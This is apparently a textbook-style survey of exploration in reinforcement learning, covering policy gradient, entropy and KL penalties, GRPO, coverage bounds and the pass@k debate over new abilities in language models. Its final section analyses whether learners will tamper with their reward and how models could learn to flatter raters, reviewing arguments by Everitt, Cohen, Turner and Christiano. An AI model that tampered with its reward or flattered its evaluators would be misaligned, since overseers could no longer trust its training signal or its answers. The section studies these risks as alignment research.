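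Having more actions makes the problem harder. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a continuous-time approximation with two nearly equal good actions and many poor ones. As the learner abandons the poor actions, it also picks one of the good ones more or less at random. To avoid regret that grows linearly with time, the learning rate must be on the order of the squared gap between the two good actions, so a gap of 0.01 requires a rate on the order of 0.0001. A companion paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026), proves a logarithmic regret bound for ordinary discrete steps with rates about this small.

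*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) proves that the continuous-time version also converges for any constant learning rate. When the rewards have unit variance, it proves logarithmic regret for rates up to about twice the gap divided by the number of actions. The regret bound contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of actions, which explains the apparent conflict with Lattimore's example. With ten actions, gaps between 0.1 and 1, and a rate of 0.01, the constant is above $10^{14}$, so the bound is uninformative for any run of realistic length.

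### Entropy bonuses

Designers often add a term to the objective that discourages the policy from becoming too certain. The most common is an entropy bonus, $\tau H(\pi)$, where

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi(a)$$

is largest when all actions are equally likely, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the bonus. For a single choice, the policy that maximises expected reward plus the bonus is

$$\pi(a) \propto e^{r(a)/\tau}$$

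With $\tau = 0.1$, the three-action learner would ideally choose A 95.3% of the time, B 4.7% and C 0.004%. A learner that reached this policy would try every action infinitely often, but it would never become greedy.

Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, proved exponentially fast convergence for some policies that use features in continuous state and action spaces. Their result assumes exact gradients. The learner converges to the optimum of the objective with the entropy bonus, which is generally not the policy with the highest reward. To make the policy greedy in the limit, the designer would have to lower $\tau$ to zero slowly enough to keep the sum of each action's probabilities infinite.

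An entropy bonus also does little to bring back an action that has almost disappeared. On average, it changes the preference for $a$ by $\eta\,\tau\,\pi(a)\,(-\ln\pi(a) - H)$ per update, which approaches zero as $\pi(a)$ does. For an action with probability $10^{-6}$ in a nearly deterministic policy, with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, the preference rises by only about $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ per update.

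Agarwal and colleagues analyse a stronger alternative, a log barrier, which adds $\lambda$ times the average of $\ln \pi(a)$ over all actions to the objective. With three actions and $\lambda = 0.1$, the barrier raises the same preference by about 0.033 per update, however rare the action is. It too changes the optimum unless the designer gradually reduces $\lambda$ toward zero.

Unlike the count-based bonuses of the previous section, neither term depends on what the agent has already tried. An action tried a million times gets the same push as an untried action with the same probability. When training uses sampled experience, the push also applies only in states that the agent visits, so it does not direct the agent to a distant room it has never entered.

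### The KL penalty

When designers train language models, they often penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is usually the base model, the pretrained model from which reinforcement learning starts, or a fine-tuned version of it. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

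$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

For a language model, we can treat each complete response to a prompt as one action. The best policy under the penalty is then

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

The penalty helps preserve responses that the reference model gives often, so training is less likely to eliminate them after early bad luck. It gives little protection to responses that the reference model rarely gives. Suppose a response has a probability of $10^{-9}$ under the reference model and earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, even the ideal policy would give that response only about once in 45,000 samples. Lowering $\beta$ allows a larger increase in that probability but also weakens the protection for common responses. At any fixed $\beta$ above zero, the ideal policy is generally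 not greedy.

### GRPO and groups with equal rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method common for language models, compares several responses to the same prompt. For each prompt the model samples $G$ rollouts, or complete responses, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each rollout's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

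The update raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of responses with negative ones. In a group of 16 with one correct answer, rewarded with 1, and 15 wrong ones, rewarded with 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong one −0.26. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the rewards cause no update. (A KL penalty, if there is one, still acts.)

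Groups with no success are common on hard tasks. If each rollout succeeds with probability 0.01, a group of 16 contains no success with probability $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%.

| Success probability per rollout | Groups of 16 with any success | Groups of 64 with any success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 0.0064% |

The group average acts as a baseline and prevents the kind of commitment in the three-action example. If all 16 choices are B, the policy doesn't change, so repeating B no longer makes A rarer. But A can still lose probability when it isn't in the group. Suppose A has a probability of 1%, and B and C have 49.5% each. If a group contains eight Bs and eight Cs, with an advantage of 1 for B and −1 for C, one update with $\eta = 1$, averaged over the group, lowers the probability of A to 0.89%.

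GRPO also changes how often particular steps appear within responses. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that GRPO favours features that are more common in a group's successes than in its failures. Suppose a dubious shortcut appears in one of four successes and six of twelve failures. GRPO makes it less likely, because 25% is below 50%. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model only to imitate its successful responses, would copy the shortcut from the one success.

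Neither method can learn from a successful response that the model never samples. Changing the prompts can produce the first successes. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) added two solved examples to half of the prompts at the start of training and steadily reduced this share to zero. On problems in Q, a programming language that is rare in training data, this raised the success rate after training from 5.0% with ordinary GRPO to 26.3%, measured without examples in the prompt. With RLOO, another policy gradient method, the examples raised success at sorting words from 20% to 67% but lowered it on matrix problems from 8.7% to 1.7%.

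## Measuring what a pretrained language model will try

Solved examples in the prompt help because a language model can learn only from the responses it samples, and it can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A model writes its responses in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ different responses of 100 tokens. No training run could try each of them once, let alone infinitely often. When reinforcement learning starts, the model tries the responses that pretraining has made likely.

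### The chance that a behaviour appears during training

Suppose each rollout independently shows a behaviour with a fixed probability $p$. The behaviour then appears at least once in $n$ rollouts with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. The table gives this probability for a run of 60,000 rollouts, or 3,750 groups of 16.

| Probability per rollout | Expected appearances | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
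| $10^{-4}$ | 6 | 99.8% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.6 | 45% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.06 | 6% |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.006 | 0.6% |

Training shifts these odds because every update changes the model's probabilities. Suppose a behaviour starts with a probability of $10^{-6}$ per rollout, and that probability doubles every 10,000 rollouts, perhaps because the behaviour shares steps with responses that earn reward. Its chance of appearing during the run is 47%. If the probability halves every 10,000 rollouts instead, the chance is 2%.

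A developer can test the base model before training, but finding no instances of a behaviour is weaker evidence that the model won't try it than it looks. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Invisible Leash?* that seeing no success in 8,192 samples shows with 95% confidence only that the success probability is below about 0.00037. A behaviour with that probability would appear about 22 times in 60,000 rollouts. To lower this bound to $10^{-6}$, the developer would need about three million samples with no appearances.

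The test should also use the same sampling settings as training. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%. At a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely, the second token's probability falls to about 0.05%. With top-p sampling at 0.95, the model draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. The first token meets that threshold alone, so the model never picks the second.

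### How the best response can become rarer

The previous section showed how early luck can leave an agent unlikely to try the best action. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that the same can happen without bad luck, in REINFORCE with exact gradients.

For example, suppose the best response earns a reward of 1 and has a probability of 17%, while a good one earns 0.9 and has a probability of 50%. The remaining 33% is divided among a vast number of responses that earn nothing, so the average reward is 0.62. With a learning rate of 1, the preference for the good response rises by 0.14 and that for the best by only 0.065, because the good one is more common. After the update, the probability of the good response rises to 52.9% and that of the best falls to 16.7%, while the average reward rises to 0.64.

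The effect is mild here and later reverses. Huang and colleagues construct a harder case, in which the base model needs at most six samples on average to produce an optimal response. Drawing 26 responses and keeping the best would give an optimal one with at least 99% probability. But before REINFORCE can get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal reward, the number of samples needed to see an optimal response grows to about $e^{c/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$ for some constant $c$. If $c$ were 1, this would be 22,000 samples for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the number of updates REINFORCE needs grows at least as fast as this number of samples. They call this coverage collapse.

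A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the optimum, but a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best response has almost disappeared. Huang and colleagues instead recommend a strong penalty towards a reference policy that the designer regularly replaces with the current one, so that the policy improves in small, safe steps. They prove that this works for policies that compute preferences from fixed features, but the proof does not cover networks whose weights all change.

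Practitioners had already adopted such resets for other reasons. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run in which scores on programming problems suddenly dropped, and other runs in which progress stalled while the KL divergence jumped. Resetting the reference policy and the optimizer's state allowed training to continue.

### How much sampling a rare response requires

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask how much work any learner must do to find responses that the base model rarely gives. Their measure is the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the probability of a response under the target policy and under the base model:

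$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, and the target $\pi^*$ is the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. A high coefficient means poor coverage. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the hardest cases, the number of responses the learner must draw is at least of the order of

$$\min\Bigl\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\Bigr\}$$

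where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The second term reflects the penalty, which keeps the target from giving any response more than $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ times as often as the base model does.

This is a simplified form. For rewards up to 1, the full theorem has $e^{1/(2\beta)}$ as the second term and a third term that depends on the number of features $d$ and stops mattering once $d$ reaches $1/\beta^3$. A learner can avoid the bound only by asking for the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible responses.

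In the previous section's example, one response earns 1 and all others earn 0, and the reference model gives that one response a probability of $10^{-9}$. The table shows the bound for problems with the same coverage, leaving out constant factors.

| $\beta$ | Target probability of the rare response | Coverage coefficient, and draws by the simplified bound | Draws by the full theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
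| 0.1 | 0.002% | 22,000 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 33% | $3 \times 10^8$ | 22,000 |
| 0.02 | almost 100% | $10^9$ | $10^9$ |

A weaker penalty allows a better target policy, but finding that policy takes more draws. Drawing a billion responses of 1,000 tokens each means generating a trillion tokens.

In the proof, one valuable response is hidden among many others. The learner can draw responses from the base model until the valuable one appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws. Or it can search for a setting of the policy's parameters that makes that response likely, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of features.

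### Why a bonus saves rewards but not computation

Foster and colleagues count draws from the model separately from reward queries, in which the learner asks for a response's reward. Draws take computing time. Reward queries can take more time or labor, for example when a person or a slow proof checker has to judge each response.

Training methods without a bonus for novelty may need as many reward queries as draws. Online DPO, for example, samples pairs of responses from the current model and learns from the difference in their rewards. XPO, which Xie and colleagues published in 2024, adds a novelty bonus to Online DPO's training objective. The number of reward queries then grows only as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, however poor the coverage. With $d = 100$ features and a tolerated shortfall of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about a million queries, even if the coverage coefficient is a billion.

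But XPO still has to find the responses that its bonus favours. An R-max agent can search its table for the untried action with the highest estimated value, but no program can search through $10^{500}$ responses. The bonus also makes XPO's objective non-convex, so an optimiser can get stuck in a poor solution. Nobody has shown how to optimise this objective in a reasonable time, even for simple policies.

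SpannerSampling, the method that Foster and colleagues propose, lets the base model do the searching:

1. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model and computes how their features differ.
2. It asks for the rewards of a pair only if this difference is new compared with the pairs already judged.
3. It fits a reward model to the judged pairs.
4. It draws more responses from the base model, accepts them with probabilities that favour high predicted reward, asks for their true rewards and refits the model.

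Novelty here is a number computed from a representation of the response. If $\varphi$ is the difference between the features of a pair, and the matrix $\Sigma$ adds up $\varphi\varphi^\top$ over the judged pairs plus a small constant on the diagonal, the novelty is

$$\sqrt{\varphi^\top \Sigma^{-1} \varphi}$$

The same formula can give a bonus for single responses. If each response had its own feature, the bonus would be about $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tries, like the count-based bonuses for tables. When responses share features, judging one also lowers the bonus for similar ones, so the learner does not have to count every response separately.

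SpannerSampling limits the number of reward queries no matter how many responses it draws. The number of draws grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, multiplied by other factors, so the lower bound applies to this method too.

Exploring within a response can take far fewer tries than sampling whole responses. Suppose a solution has 20 tokens and the base model gives each correct token a probability of 0.1. The whole solution then has a probability of $10^{-20}$, but the model needs only about ten tries to produce the correct token at any single position. Foster and colleagues prove that, under an additional assumption about the optimal policy, a learner that explores step by step can rely on the base model's coverage of single tokens instead of its coverage of whole responses. The learner must be able to return to a partly written response and continue from there, which is easy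 with text.

### Pass@k and the limits of the base model

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If a single response to problem $i$ is correct with probability $s_i$, the expected value over $N$ problems is

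$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-(1-s_i)^k\bigr)$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large $k$. Suppose a base model solves each problem with probability 10%, while the trained model solves half of them with probability 80% and never solves the rest. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 40%, but pass@100 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO and related methods, rewarding only correct answers. The trained models did better at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics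 questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. When the researchers trained a model themselves, its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses could explain part of the base models' success, since a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved in GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset. The base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is even less likely to explain success in programming, where a response must pass a series of tests.

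They also conclude that the trained models' reasoning already exists in the base model, because the base model gives it low perplexity. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so a perplexity of 1.2 means that a typical token has a probability of about 1/1.2, or 83%. This evidence is weaker, partly because it covers only two problems. Also, a particular 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of only about $10^{-79}$. The same argument may be written in many equivalent ways, but perplexity does not show how often the base model would produce any of them.

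Wu and colleagues compared models question by question. Their main test case was ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA researchers had trained for unusually long with GRPO, a KL penalty and repeated resets of the reference model. Four of ProRL's creators co-wrote the comparison. Given 1,024 to 16,384 samples per question, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model did not and failed on 175 that the base model solved. Both solved 2,388, and neither solved 793.

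Chance alone would not produce such an imbalance between lost and gained questions. If two models each had a 1/8,192 probability of solving a question on each attempt, a comparison using 8,192 samples from each would count the question as lost 23% of the time and as gained equally often. The raw totals make the result look more lopsided than it is, because the base model already solved most of the questions. ProRL gained 5.7% of the questions that the base model had failed and lost 6.8% of those the base model had solved.

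The tasks also differ greatly. The table shows four from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. The final columns give results for the largest number of samples in each test.

| Task | Base, pass@1 | ProRL, pass@1 | Largest $k$ | Base | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Colouring graphs with 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
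| ARC-1D (finding the rule behind rows of numbers) | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

The dice task shows why claims about what lies "outside the support" of a base model depend on the number of samples. The support is the set of responses with a probability above zero. A language model computes its probabilities with a softmax, so every possible response is in the support unless sampling is truncated, as with top-p. In practice, "outside the support" means that a solution did not appear in a certain number of samples. The dice problems seemed beyond the base model after four samples per problem, but it had solved all of them after 8,192. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of samples $k$, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution.

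Wu and colleagues prove that the ideal update for a right-or-wrong reward with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor, which is at least 1, so this reweighting alone could never lower pass@k. The losses probably occur because real training samples only a few responses per prompt, and an update for one problem changes the model's answers to others. In a comparison on the same problems, supervised training on written solutions raised pass@256 on Minerva from 63.2% to 66.9%, while DAPO, a variant of GRPO, lowered it to 55.2%. DAPO still had the better pass@1, at 40.8% against 36.0%.

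Both studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters. They show that common training recipes often increase reliability while reducing breadth, but not that every recipe must do so or that much larger runs behave the same way.

### Reports of new abilities

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) drew the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*, reporting that with long training their model found strategies "inaccessible to base models, even under extensive sampling". Later results for ProRL support this for some tasks, such as ARC-1D, at the sampling budgets tested. On graph colouring, most of the advantage disappears with enough samples, although an 88% chance of success on the first attempt is still a large practical gain over needing thousands of attempts.

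In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that new abilities come from combining old ones. Their model first learns single functions and then receives reward for applying one function to the result of another. Their published data include training problems with one or two functions and test problems at level eight. They report that skill at combining functions also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic steps. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data did not produce this transfer. But their base model was large and pretrained, so it may already have seen similar combinations.

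Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew everything it had seen. In this language, a symbol can stand for a string of others. If b stands for dff and c for ae, a single step can replace dff with b, or ae with c. After pretraining on chains of such steps, the model had to reduce long strings to a single symbol. It had to write out each step within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

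Abdulsalam and colleagues divided the test problems by difficulty into five groups of 16. With 1,024 samples per problem, the pretrained model solved 62.5% of the easiest group, 18.75% of the second, 6.25% of the third and none of the two hardest. After GRPO training, the model reliably solved problems in the two hardest groups with only 16 samples. The training set contained no problems that hard.

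The pretrained model's complete failure on 32 problems is stronger evidence than failure on one. By the same calculation as before, its average success probability on them was below about 0.009%. The experiment shows that training made the solutions thousands of times more likely, but not that they were impossible for the pretrained model.

### How known steps combine into unlikely responses

The trained model solved the hard problems with shortcuts, although pretraining contained only single replacements. If bc reduces to a, and ae reduces to c, the model can replace bae with a in one step instead of two. It can also make two independent replacements at once, such as dffae to bc. The researchers classified every step and found that these shortcuts were valid, and that the first kind became more common than single replacements after about 12,500 training iterations.

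Training on easy problems can lead a model to responses that sampling from the base model would miss. Suppose a hard problem requires five shortcuts, and the base model takes each independently with probability 1%. It then solves the problem about once in ten billion attempts. An easier problem that requires only one shortcut is solved about once in a hundred attempts, so a group of 16 rollouts has a 15% chance of containing a success. If training on easy problems raises the probability of each shortcut to 80%, the model will solve the hard problem on 33% of its attempts, even though it has never trained on a hard problem.

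The coverage coefficient for the hard problem is at least three billion, but training did not need to draw three billion responses. This does not contradict the lower bound, because its proof uses a single prompt with one hidden response and no easier problems that lead towards it. When parts of a response earn reward on other prompts, the base model's probability of the complete response can badly underestimate how likely training is to find it. This applies to unwanted behaviour as much as to solutions.

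The process starts only if the model solves enough of the easy problems, and pretraining affects whether it does. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often replacements followed one another in the pretraining data. With few such chains, the model never reliably learned shortcuts. Adding more replacements without chaining them did not help.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. The starting model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted its token limit but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 samples. In four increasingly hard groups of 40 problems, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 after GRPO training, with 16 samples per problem. Each of these solutions used a valid shortcut. The model also used a shortcut that training had never required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

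In other experiments, models did not always combine the skills they had learned. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but almost always failed on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on individual skills might not be enough for combined tasks, whereas training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills. These findings are consistent with those of Yuan and colleagues, who rewarded the combinations themselves.

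*Select and Improve* (2026) also rewarded combinations, but its results conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues. Its models worked on chains of three to five arithmetic problems, in which each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning helped considerably if the earlier supervised training had included chains of two, but not at all if it had included only single problems. Without those examples, the models may have chained steps so rarely that almost no rollout earned a reward. Yuan and colleagues may have started from a model that already chained steps occasionally.

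### Widening what the model tries

The simplest remedy is to sample more. Increasing the group size from 16 to 512 rollouts raises the chance of sampling a response with probability 0.001 at least once from 1.6% to 40%. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* proposes this approach to get past a plateau that ProRL reached after thousands of steps. But the benefit depends on the number of rollouts. When Yue and colleagues raised it from 8 to 32 per prompt, pass@k improved only slightly, and the base model still overtook the trained one.

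A different opening can also change what the model samples. Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, put short descriptions of different reasoning strategies before mathematics problems, without any training. This improved pass@k for small and moderate $k$, while plain number labels rarely helped. The improvement shrank as $k$ grew, so the descriptions mostly helped the model find, in fewer samples, solutions it would have found anyway. That can still help in training, where a group often contains only 8 or 16 rollouts.

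They then replaced the descriptions with trainable prefixes, which are lists of numbers that the model reads like tokens, and left the model itself unchanged. To keep the prefixes from all producing the same kind of response, they trained a classifier to guess from each response which prefix $z$ had produced it. The total reward for a response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y) + \beta \ln q(z \mid x,y)$$

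where $q(z \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct prefix and $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus. A response earns more if it is both correct and recognisably different from those of the other prefixes. Pass@4 was up to 11.6% higher than with standard training. Four samples are too few to tell whether the prefixes also uncovered solutions that the base model would miss in thousands.

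Solved examples bring in information from outside the model, so they can help where more sampling would not. In experiments by Agashe and colleagues with the programming language Q, the starting model solved 0% of the problems without examples and 0.4% with them. Ordinary GRPO mainly taught it to write valid code, which it did 89% of the time. The model trained with examples wrote valid code only 81% of the time but solved about five times as many problems as the one trained with ordinary GRPO. On a separate puzzle task, they found that training worked best when half of the prompts contained examples at the start. With too many, the model explored too little on its own.

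These methods also differ in what the designer has to know in advance. Extra rollouts require no knowledge of the solution, strategy descriptions require a rough idea of possible approaches, and solved examples require actual solutions. In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) developed a method that needs no labelled examples to separate the strategies mixed together in a model's responses. It might let a designer direct exploration towards rare strategies, but they have not yet tested it in reinforcement learning.

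## Deciding whether a convergence theorem covers reward tampering

Training may lead a model to tamper with its reward. Some researchers have argued that reinforcement learners must do so, because the convergence theorems guarantee convergence to an optimal policy and tampering brings the most reward. The best-known reply is that the theorems assume an agent that tries everything, which no real agent does. This reply is right about the theorems, but it leaves open whether real agents will tamper.

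### The argument that learners must tamper

The argument's premises are that tampering brings more reward than any other behaviour and that the learner converges to whatever policy brings the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gave the argument a formal basis. In the paper's model, the true reward reflects what the designer wants, but tampering, a faulty sensor or a badly chosen reward function can make the observed reward differ from it. Under the usual conditions, a tabular Q-learner converges to the policy that is optimal for the observed reward.

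They illustrated this on a grid of 25 cells. A few goal cells had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt cell had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A Q-learner with a constant ε of 0.1 ran for a million steps. Over 100 runs, its average observed reward was 0.924 and its average true reward was 0.0092. The learner spent almost all its time in the corrupt cell, even though the observed reward there was only 0.1 higher than in a goal cell.

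A second theorem, by Cohen and colleagues, gives a similar conclusion without tables. It concerns agents that must succeed in every computable environment, and was described earlier for the agent's destruction, but it holds for any event, including reward tampering. With probability one, a strongly optimal agent of this kind either tampers with its reward at some point or stops having recurring opportunities to do so. The proof assumes that no course of action brings almost maximal reward forever, and successful tampering might violate that assumption. But if tampering that brings such reward stays available, the agent's own value must approach the maximum, so it has to tamper or find something equally good.

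The first premise needs checking in each environment. Suppose working gives a reward of 1 per step, tampering gives 10, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Working forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and tampering forever is worth 100. If the operators permanently shut the agent down after its first attempt, tampering is worth 10, the same as working forever. If that attempt also gives a reward below 10, working is optimal, and the theorem implies that the learner will not tamper.

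### A learner that can work or tamper

Suppose nobody shuts the agent down and every action leads back to the same single state. Working gives a reward of 1, tampering gives 10, and all other actions give 0. The agent uses Q-learning with a table that starts at 0, chooses work when estimates are tied, and explores with probability $\varepsilon = 0.9/n$ on its $n$-th visit to the state. This schedule is GLIE, so with suitable step sizes the agent ends up tampering with probability one.

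How soon it first tries tampering depends on the number of actions $m$. As long as work remains the greedy action, the probability that the agent has not tried tampering after $N$ visits is

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl(1-\frac{0.9}{m\,n}\Bigr)$$

| Number of actions | Untried after 12 visits | Untried after a million visits | Half of all runs have tried it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 1.2% | visit 4 |
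| 1,000 | 99.7% | 98.7% | about visit $10^{334}$ |

The same theorem covers both agents. For the agent with 1,000 actions, it gives no useful information about any run that could take place.

The effect of a try depends on the step size and on what the agent has already learned. Once the estimate for work has settled at 10, the first try of tampering has a target of 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. With a step size of 1, the estimate for tampering rises to 19 and the agent switches immediately. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate after $k$ tries is $19\,(1-0.9^k)$, which is 9.9 after seven tries and 10.8 after eight. The agent therefore needs eight tries, which are infrequent under the schedule. If an agent with three actions starts with work already at 10, the chance of eight tries in a million visits is about 7%. The expected number of tries reaches eight only after about $2 \times 10^{11}$ visits.

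An agent that starts from an empty table is much easier to divert. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for work rises by about 0.1 per visit at first. A single try of tampering raises that action's estimate to at least 1, which is enough to make tampering the greedy action if the try comes within the first twelve visits. With three actions, this happens in 64% of runs.

### Turner's reply

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the second premise in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". He argued that we should not expect reinforcement learning to produce, by default, agents that reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He also argued that the convergence theorems give no reason to expect such agents.

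An embodied agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so capable agents will not explore that way. They won't try every method of tampering either, so the convergence theorems don't apply to them. Turner later made the same point about language models, which will not try every possible sequence of tokens even once. An agent that could alter its own training could also set its learning rate to zero, which would violate the theorems' condition on step sizes.

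Turner also described what reward does to an agent during training. Suppose people train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to the bin, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. If the robot has never seized the button, no reward has strengthened seizing it. The robot may understand that pressing the button would change its future behaviour and still have no motive to press it.

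Almost every agent of practical interest fails the infinite exploration condition, partly because irreversible actions can make it impossible to visit every state-action pair infinitely often. But the theorems' conditions are sufficient, not necessary. When one fails, convergence is no longer guaranteed, and we can't infer from the failure what the agent will do instead.

The example also shows that an agent can learn to tamper without meeting the condition of infinite exploration. If the agent with 1,000 actions has no random exploration and every entry in its table starts at 200, it acts greedily and so doesn't meet the condition. But the value of each action it tries falls to 190 or less, so the untried actions have the highest values. The agent therefore tries tampering within its first thousand visits and eventually does nothing else.

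Turner's illustration of the theorems also has a gap, because it uses value iteration, which needs an accurate model of the environment but no exploration. Value iteration repeatedly recomputes the value of every state from that model. If a drug on the other side of the world carries a huge reward, its value spreads back to the agent's present position. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1,000 that lies 100 steps away is worth 366 now. The reply about exploration applies to agents that learn from their own tries, but not to an agent that can plan.

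Turner later amended the argument. In 2022 it seemed to Turner that an agent would learn to do its tasks long before it had any concept of reward, so thoughts about reward would come too late to become its main motive. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts such as "what will the grader reward here?" can therefore occur in the first rollouts, and training can strengthen them. By 2025 Turner considered reward-seeking more likely than before, both for this reason and because models may have picked up the idea that clever AI systems pursue reward, but still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it spontaneously.

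In the example, the amendment changes the starting probabilities. An agent that explores uniformly among 1,000 actions almost never finds tampering. If a pretrained model instead attempts tampering in 1% of rollouts from the start, the chance of at least one attempt within 1,000 rollouts is 99.996%, however many other responses are possible.

### Small gaps between reward and task

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that the dispute does not depend on rare actions. Rewards in practice never match the intended task exactly. A person who rates answers has tastes and blind spots, and a test suite doesn't check everything. A policy that considers what will earn reward therefore earns slightly more of it, throughout training, than one that just does the task. Gradient descent can strengthen this difference even if the agent never finds a hidden button.

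A small reward advantage for a common behavior can change a model's behavior faster than a large advantage for a rare one. Suppose that raters give plain answers an average reward of 0.80 and flattering answers 0.82, and that 10% of the model's answers are flattering at first. With the exact policy gradient and a learning rate of 1, flattering answers reach 90% after about 660 updates. Suppose instead that the model chooses between normal work with a reward of 1 and tampering with a reward of 10, and that tampering starts with a probability of one in a million. The reward gap is 450 times as large, but tampering takes about 56,000 updates to reach 90%. If the learner samples one response per update instead of using exact gradients, tampering first appears at about the millionth update on average.

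GRPO narrows the difference further because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group. If one response gets a higher reward than the others, which all get 1, its advantage is the same whether its reward is 1.02 or 10. A large reward from tampering therefore produces no larger an advantage than a small one from flattery.

Christiano's objection is strong against the claim that reward-seeking needs unusual exploration. It is weaker as an argument about tampering, because an agent that has learned to flatter its raters has not learned to alter its reward process. Flattery is connected to tampering only if training produces something general, such as a habit of working out what the grader wants and doing it. Turner's defenders point out that reward alone cannot determine whether this happens. Wherever reward and task agree, a policy that pursues the task behaves the same as one that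 pursues the reward, so training strengthens either one.

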